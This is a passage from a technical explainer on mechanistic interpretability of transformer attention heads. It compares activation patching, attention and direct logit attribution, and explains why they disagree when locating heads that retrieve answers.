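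The patching result also casts doubt on a relay. If a relay token had copied "Rocky" in the middle layers, a later patch at the original position would have left that copy in place, and it should have shifted the answer back towards "Rocky". But the patch worked fully until the late layers, so any relay in these prompts was probably minor or formed late. The estimated effect of blocking is also rough, since it comes from only seven facts and has a 95% interval of 41% to 81%.

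Evidence for relays is stronger in a different task, assembling a word that the tokenizer has split into several tokens. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studied this by corrupting the positions between the first token and the last, then measuring how well the last position still represented the word. The researchers compared pairs of words with the same tokens at the corrupted positions, so any loss had to come from disrupting information that those positions had collected from elsewhere. In five-token words, each position passed on information about the first token during a window of two or three layers, and the window moved one layer deeper with each position.

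Corrupting all the intermediate positions together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects, 1.4 times as much for four-token words and 1.6 times as much for five-token words. When only one relay was corrupted, the intact ones partly made up for it. An experiment that blocks one relay at a time will therefore underestimate what they carry together.

Relays can also hold address information. In the task with letters inside shapes, Gandikota and colleagues found 16 heads that carry the choice of panel from the shape's name to a later colon. They replaced these heads' value vectors at a single token with those from a second prompt. The model then gave the letter in the second prompt's chosen panel in 47.3% of cases when the token was the shape's name, and in 9.9% when it was the question mark. The question mark is the same in every prompt, so its vector must have contained information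 copied from the shape's name. A test that counted only attention to the shape's name would miss this route.

A researcher can check a suspected relay in the box prompt by first splitting the later head's output by source position, which shows whether "apple" comes from the comma. The researcher can then block the comma's attention to "apple" in the earlier layers. If the later head still attends to the comma but stops writing "apple", it was reading a copy of "apple" stored at the comma.

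## When patching disagrees with the other two tests

Patching can contradict the other two tests in either direction. A head may attend to "apple" on nearly every prompt and rank it first in its readout, yet patching the head barely changes the answer. Patching another head may change the answer from "apple" to "cat" even though that head never attends to an object or writes the name of one. Much of the disagreement arises because the result of patching also depends on how every later layer responds, while attention and readout describe only the head itself during a normal run.

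### Why a value-fetching head can look unimportant

The simplest explanation for an apparent disagreement is that many heads contribute to the answer, so patching one of them doesn't change it. The results are still compatible in this case, because the small fall in the logit of "apple" can match the head's direct logit attribution.

Backup heads create a real disagreement between patching and the other two tests, because they replace what the patch removes. Wang and colleagues first described them in GPT-2 small. When they knocked out all three name mover heads, most of the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one remained.

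Suppressing heads can reduce the effect that patching measures, even when no other head takes over the patched head's role. Suppose a value fetcher adds 2 to the logit of "apple" and a later suppressing head, such as head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, subtracts 1.2 in response. Patching the value fetcher removes both the contribution and the suppression, so the logit falls by only 0.8.

The final rescaling can also compensate for a removed head. Each logit is a dot product divided by $r$, the scale of the final residual stream. Suppose the dot products for "apple" and "cat" are 120 and 90 and $r$ is 10, which gives logits of 12 and 9. Removing a head that supplies 10 of the 120 would lower the "apple" logit to 11 if $r$ stayed the same. But removing the head may also shorten the residual stream. If $r$ falls to 9.5, the "apple" logit is 110 / 9.5 = 11.6, a fall of only 0.4, and the "cat" logit rises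 to 9.5. The difference between the two logits falls from 3 to 2.1, close to the 2 expected with a fixed scale, so it is the safer measure here. Patching usually changes $r$ less than ablation does, because it replaces the head's output with another of similar length.

### Patching heads together

Patching several heads at once can reveal effects that don't appear when each head is patched alone. Comparing the joint effect with the sum of the single effects also gives a clue to how the heads are connected. The table shows how far the logit of "apple" falls for three invented pairs of heads.

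| Relationship | Patch head 1 | Patch head 2 | Patch both | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads write the value | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | equals the sum |
| Head 2 is a backup for head 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | exceeds the sum |
| Head 1 passes the address to head 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | is less than the sum |

Single patches make both heads in the backup pair look unimportant, but patching both together removes the value and its replacement. In the address pair, patching head 2 as well as head 1 adds nothing, because patching head 1 already stops head 2 from fetching "apple". The joint effect should be compared with the sum of the single effects in logits. Even when the heads work independently, patching both can flip more answers than the two single patches combined, because it may take several small logit changes to overturn the leading answer.

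*The Key Handoff* patched a group of heads in hybrid models, in which recurrent layers replace most of the attention layers and keep a running summary of the text. The test used questions that take two steps. A prompt might state that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, then ask where the ball is. The model has to work out "Alice" first, then use the name to look up the place. The actual prompts used letter codes instead of names and numbers instead of places.

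The researchers took the residual stream at the final position from a prompt where Alice was in the office and patched it into a prompt where she was in the garden. They patched it in just before the attention layer that contributes most to turning the name into an answer. This raised the logit of "garden", which means the vector carried a usable name as well as any information it held about the old answer. They then recorded how the patch changed each head's output in that layer, and added only the changes for eight chosen heads to an otherwise normal run.

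In Nemotron-3 Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, those eight heads reproduced 96% of the effect when the researchers varied the facts in the receiving prompt, and 93% when they varied the name. All 63 random sets of eight heads reproduced less. The other 24 heads in the layer had a slight opposite effect, so all 32 together reproduced only about 85%. The eight chosen heads reproduced 98% to 104% of the effect in Nemotron-H but only 69% to 75% in Granite-H, where the other heads contributed more.

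This is good evidence that a small group of heads can be enough, but it doesn't show that patching each one alone would fail. The researchers chose the eight by ranking heads in a patching test on separate examples, so at least some of them probably had a visible effect by themselves.

In Nano, a later layer can also partly compensate for an earlier one. Two of its attention layers turn the name into an answer. In a normal run, blocking the first layer's heads lowered the answer's logit by 0.74, and blocking the second's lowered it by 0.38. When the researchers disrupted the name before it reached the first layer, these drops became 0.28 and 0.51. The second layer contributed more when the first had less information about the name, so its effect in a normal run understates how much it can contribute.

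Choosing a group of heads is difficult because the heads that rank highest individually may not work best together. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) compared several ways of choosing heads in Pythia-410M. They gave the model prompts with 200 symbols, a mix of Bs and Cs, and asked it to answer "various" or "successful", neither of which was correct. They measured how the logit difference between the two words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150, and called this change the count effect.

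They scored each group by how much of the count effect disappeared when they set the group's outputs to zero, plus how closely patching reproduced the effect. A perfect group would score 2. With all the Cs before the Bs, the results for twelve heads were:

- 1.41 when the researchers chose the heads jointly
- 1.35 when they took the heads whose direct contributions changed most
- 1.29 when they ranked the heads by patching them one at a time

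Single-head patching also came last in the other three arrangements of the symbols. A readout that needs no intervention therefore found slightly better groups of heads than single-head patching, even though the groups were scored using ablation and patching. The gaps are small, the single-head ranking used patches in only one direction, and the task was symbol counting rather than factual recall. Still, the results are a reason not to build a group from single-head patching scores alone.

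Larger groups aren't always better either. In separate checks on pools of eight heads, Li and colleagues found that adding a head lowered the combined score in 17% to 31% of cases.

### Large effects from heads that don't handle the answer

Heads that carry address information, such as LLaMA-7B's Position Transmitters, produce the opposite disagreement. Patching them changes the answer, but they fail the other two tests.

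Attention can't move information from the final position back to earlier tokens, so a head that writes at the final position can't change the keys or value vectors that later heads read from the facts. It can change those heads' queries, which affects where they attend. If such a head has a large effect through later heads, the first explanation to test is therefore that its output contains address information, meaning information about where to attend. The main alternative is that an MLP at the final position converts the head's output into the answer.

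*The Key Handoff* found a similar effect in recurrent layers, which can also carry information to attention heads. In Nano, the researchers patched the outputs of four recurrent layers from a run in which the name was Bob into a run in which it was Alice. The model kept 30% of its tendency to look up Alice's place and gained 51% of its tendency to look up Bob's. Patching in outputs from a run with the same name but a different answer barely changed the lookup. These layers therefore strongly affect the answer by carrying the name the model needs to find it.

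In Nano, the researchers used layers that contributed little to the name as controls, and these produced only 2% of the lookup for Bob. In Nemotron-H, the control layers produced 26%, nearly as much as the 31% from the chosen layers. The difference was clearer in the lookup for Alice, which fell to 10% with the chosen layers but only to 72% with the controls. A researcher who measured only the rise in the new answer would have missed most of this difference.

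### Readers and writers

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, used attention to define one kind of head and patching to define another. They studied answer cues, not factual recall. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B", and looked for the heads that made a model abandon an answer it would otherwise have got right.

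A head counted as a reader if, at the last token of the prompt, its largest attention weight fell most often on the letter of the hinted option. A head counted as a writer if patching in its output from the prompt without the hint restored many right answers and its largest attention weight usually fell on something other than that letter.

The lack of overlap between readers and writers follows from the definition of a writer, which excludes heads that attend mainly to the hinted letter. The more informative results are that such writers exist and that they account for much of the patching effect. In one experiment, unrelated dialogue before the question made the base version of Llama-3.1-8B follow hints more often. Patching three readers and three writers together reversed about half of the resulting errors, and patching the writers alone reversed almost as many.

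As in *The Key Handoff*, Gupta and colleagues found that a small group of heads had a large effect. They ranked heads by patching them one at a time, then patched the top eight together. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, this reversed 69% to 92% of the errors caused by four types of hint, while patching random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

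The evidence that the readers pick up the letter and pass it to the writers is weak. Gupta and colleagues tested this path only in Gemma-2-2b, where the writers also passed on the effect of three random heads from the same layers. The hinted letter also labels one of the options, so the readers may attend to it because the model is already about to choose that option.

Changing the readers' attention directly had a limited effect. Gupta and colleagues compared two successive training stages of the same model that differed in how strongly they followed hints. They rescaled the readers' attention to the hint at one stage to match the other stage. In Tulu-3-8B, this didn't bring the hint's effect any closer to the other stage's level, and in OLMo-2-7B it closed less than half the gap.

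The same uncertainty applies to facts. A late head's top-attention accuracy could be high only because earlier heads have already made "apple" likely.

### How far the rankings overlap

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* measures the disagreement for answers retrieved from long texts. The researchers ranked heads with LOCOS, which scores what a head writes towards the answer from the relevant passage, and again by patching. They ran the model once with the passage and once with the passage removed or scrambled. They then put one head's output from the first run into the second, and measured how much the right answer gained on its strongest rival:

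$$\text{score} = \left(\ell_{\text{right}} - \ell_{\text{rival}}\right)_{\text{patched}} - \left(\ell_{\text{right}} - \ell_{\text{rival}}\right)_{\text{corrupted}}.$$

Here $\ell$ is a logit, and the rival is the wrong token with the highest logit in the corrupted run.

The two methods' top-ten lists shared two heads in Qwen3-8B (1,152 heads) and three in Gemma-3-12B (768 heads). Two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average, so the methods agree far more than chance would predict. However, a researcher who used only one method would miss at least seven of the other's top ten.

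Both methods found most of their top heads in the upper layers, but in Gemma-3-12B, LOCOS also picked several heads in the first layer that patching didn't. The paper suggests two explanations, but its results don't show which is right. LOCOS may overrate these heads because later layers cancel what they write, or patching may underrate them because other heads in the same group can compensate for them.

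Compensation by other heads would explain the result better if the researchers had removed heads, because the remaining heads could still use the passage. In this test, the passage is missing or scrambled and only one head gets its normal output back, so the others have little information to compensate with. A first-layer head could still score low because it needs other heads to pass its information on. Restoring it together with the other top heads would test this.

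Disabling the top LOCOS heads as a group badly damaged retrieval, so the paper claims only that they are important collectively, not individually. Patching each head separately also takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as LOCOS, and the researchers did it for only two of their six models.

### The case against patching as the final judge

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) argue in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* that patching can identify the wrong heads, although it seems the natural test to trust when the three disagree. It is the only one that changes what the model computes. Their task is working out a rule from examples, not recalling a fact.

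In one version, the model sees examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and has to work out 6 ? 3. Most examples use addition, but one uses a different operation, such as "7 ? 2 = 5". Across two tasks and four models, one bad example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average. When it turned a right answer from Qwen3-4B into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the bad example's rule 81% of the time.

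Jiao and colleagues divide the failure into two phases. In the early and middle layers, some heads attend heavily to particular examples, and their outputs change sharply when one of those examples is bad. In the late layers, other heads fail to favor the operation shown by the majority of examples when the examples conflict. To find these late heads, they compared direct logit attributions with and without the bad example and looked for the head whose support for the right operation fell most.

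They chose not to use patching because it could lead to the following mistake:

1. An early head picks up subtraction from the bad example.
2. The late heads receive evidence for both addition and subtraction and have to choose.
3. The researcher replaces the early head's output with its output from a prompt that has only good examples.
4. The evidence for subtraction disappears, the late heads have no conflict to settle, and the answer becomes correct.

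A researcher who relied on patching would wrongly conclude that the early head settles the conflict, when the patch only removed the need to settle it. Jiao and colleagues call such results systematic false positives. They prefer direct logit attribution because it measures what each head contributes given the evidence it actually receives. They don't test how often these false positives occur.

The argument is a sound warning against treating the answer's dependence on the early head as proof that the head plays a particular role. It doesn't make the patching result false, because the answer did depend on that head.

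Direct logit attribution can also pick heads that matter little, so neither method can establish a head's role by itself. When Jiao and colleagues disabled the late heads they had found, accuracy with a bad example rose, in relative terms, by up to 10.3% in Qwen3-0.6B but by at most 2% in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and some of the gains were smaller than their margins of error.

### Making the patch more specific

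A more specific patch can address much of this objection. For example, we can measure a head's direct effect by holding the later heads at their original outputs. The early head in the arithmetic example should then have almost no effect, because it influences the answer through the late heads. A late head that writes the operation should keep most of its effect.

A different prompt pair can also help, such as one where the bad example is "7 ? 2 = 5" in the original prompt and "7 ? 2 = 14" in the counterfactual. Both prompts then contain a conflict, so the patch can't simply remove it. For the query "6 ? 3", patching the early head should move the wrong answer from 3 (subtraction) towards 18 (multiplication), without making the right answer, 9, much more likely.

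The researcher can also patch the QK and OV parts of a head separately. Let $m_j = W_O W_V x_j$ be what position $j$ would add to the head's output if it had all the attention, and let a prime mark values from the counterfactual run. The change at position $j$ then has three parts:

$$A'_j m'_j - A_j m_j = (A'_j - A_j)\,m_j + A_j\,(m'_j - m_j) + (A'_j - A_j)(m'_j - m_j).$$

A head can have a strong effect even if patching only its attention weights and patching only its value vectors each have a weak one. The head multiplies the weights by the values, so changing both adds an extra effect, which can be larger than either separate effect. Suppose the attention weight on a position rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and the amount that position would add to the logit of "hat" at full attention rises from 1 to 5. Patching only the attention weights raises the logit by 0.6, and patching only the value vectors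 raises it by 0.8. Patching the head's whole output raises it by 3.8, of which 2.4 is the extra effect of changing both.

Li and colleagues ran split patches on one to three representative heads for each arrangement of symbols. Their match score compares the count effect, $\Delta$, with the change that the patch produces, $\Gamma$:

$$\text{match} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}.$$

A patch that reproduces the whole effect scores 1, and one that does nothing scores 0. Overshooting lowers the score.

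| Order of the symbols | Patch attention only (QK) | Patch content only (OV) |
|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Alternating | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Random | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Cs first | 0.72 | 0.61 |

In three arrangements, the change in what the heads wrote reproduced most of the effect, while the change in where they attended reproduced much less. A researcher who looked only for shifts in attention would have missed most of what these heads did. With the Cs first, both changes mattered. The two scores in each row can add up to more than 1, as they do with the Bs first (1.23), so they aren't shares of a total.

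In the box task, patching only the attention weights can move the answer towards "cat" for both a value fetcher and an address head, so the OV patch distinguishes them better. With the cup-and-hat counterfactual, the OV patch moves the answer towards "cup" for a value fetcher, but towards "cat" for an address head that picks up "second in the list" from the counterfactual's value vectors.

### Choosing the next experiment

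The table lists each pattern of disagreement with its most likely cause and an experiment that could test that cause. "Hat" stands for the counterfactual prompt's answer, and "cat" for the original object in the corresponding place.

| Pattern of disagreement | Likely cause | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The head attends to "apple" and writes it, but patching it barely changes any logit | Many heads share the work | Patch the heads together and compare the joint effect with the sum of the single effects |
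| The head attends to "apple" and writes it, but patching it raises "hat" without lowering "apple" much | Backup heads or weaker suppression make up for the loss | Hold later heads at their original outputs and measure the direct effect |
| The head attends to "apple", but its readout and patching effect are both weak | Its attention follows a prediction that earlier heads have already made | Patch those earlier heads and check whether the attention moves |
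| The head doesn't attend to an object or write one, but patching it raises "cat" | It carries the address | Patch its effect on later heads' queries alone |
| The head doesn't write an object, but patching it raises "hat" | It carries the value in a form that a later layer decodes | Measure the direct effect with later MLPs free to respond, then with them held fixed |
| Patching an early head restores the right answer, but its direct contribution is near zero | The patch removed the need for a later computation | Use a counterfactual that still requires that computation |
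| The head writes the value, but restoring it in a corrupted prompt does little | Later layers cancel its output, or it needs other heads | Hold later layers fixed, then restore it together with other high-scoring heads |
| Patching the whole output has a large effect, but patching the QK or OV part alone does not | The effect depends on attention and content changing together | Patch both parts at once and compare the result with the two separate patches |
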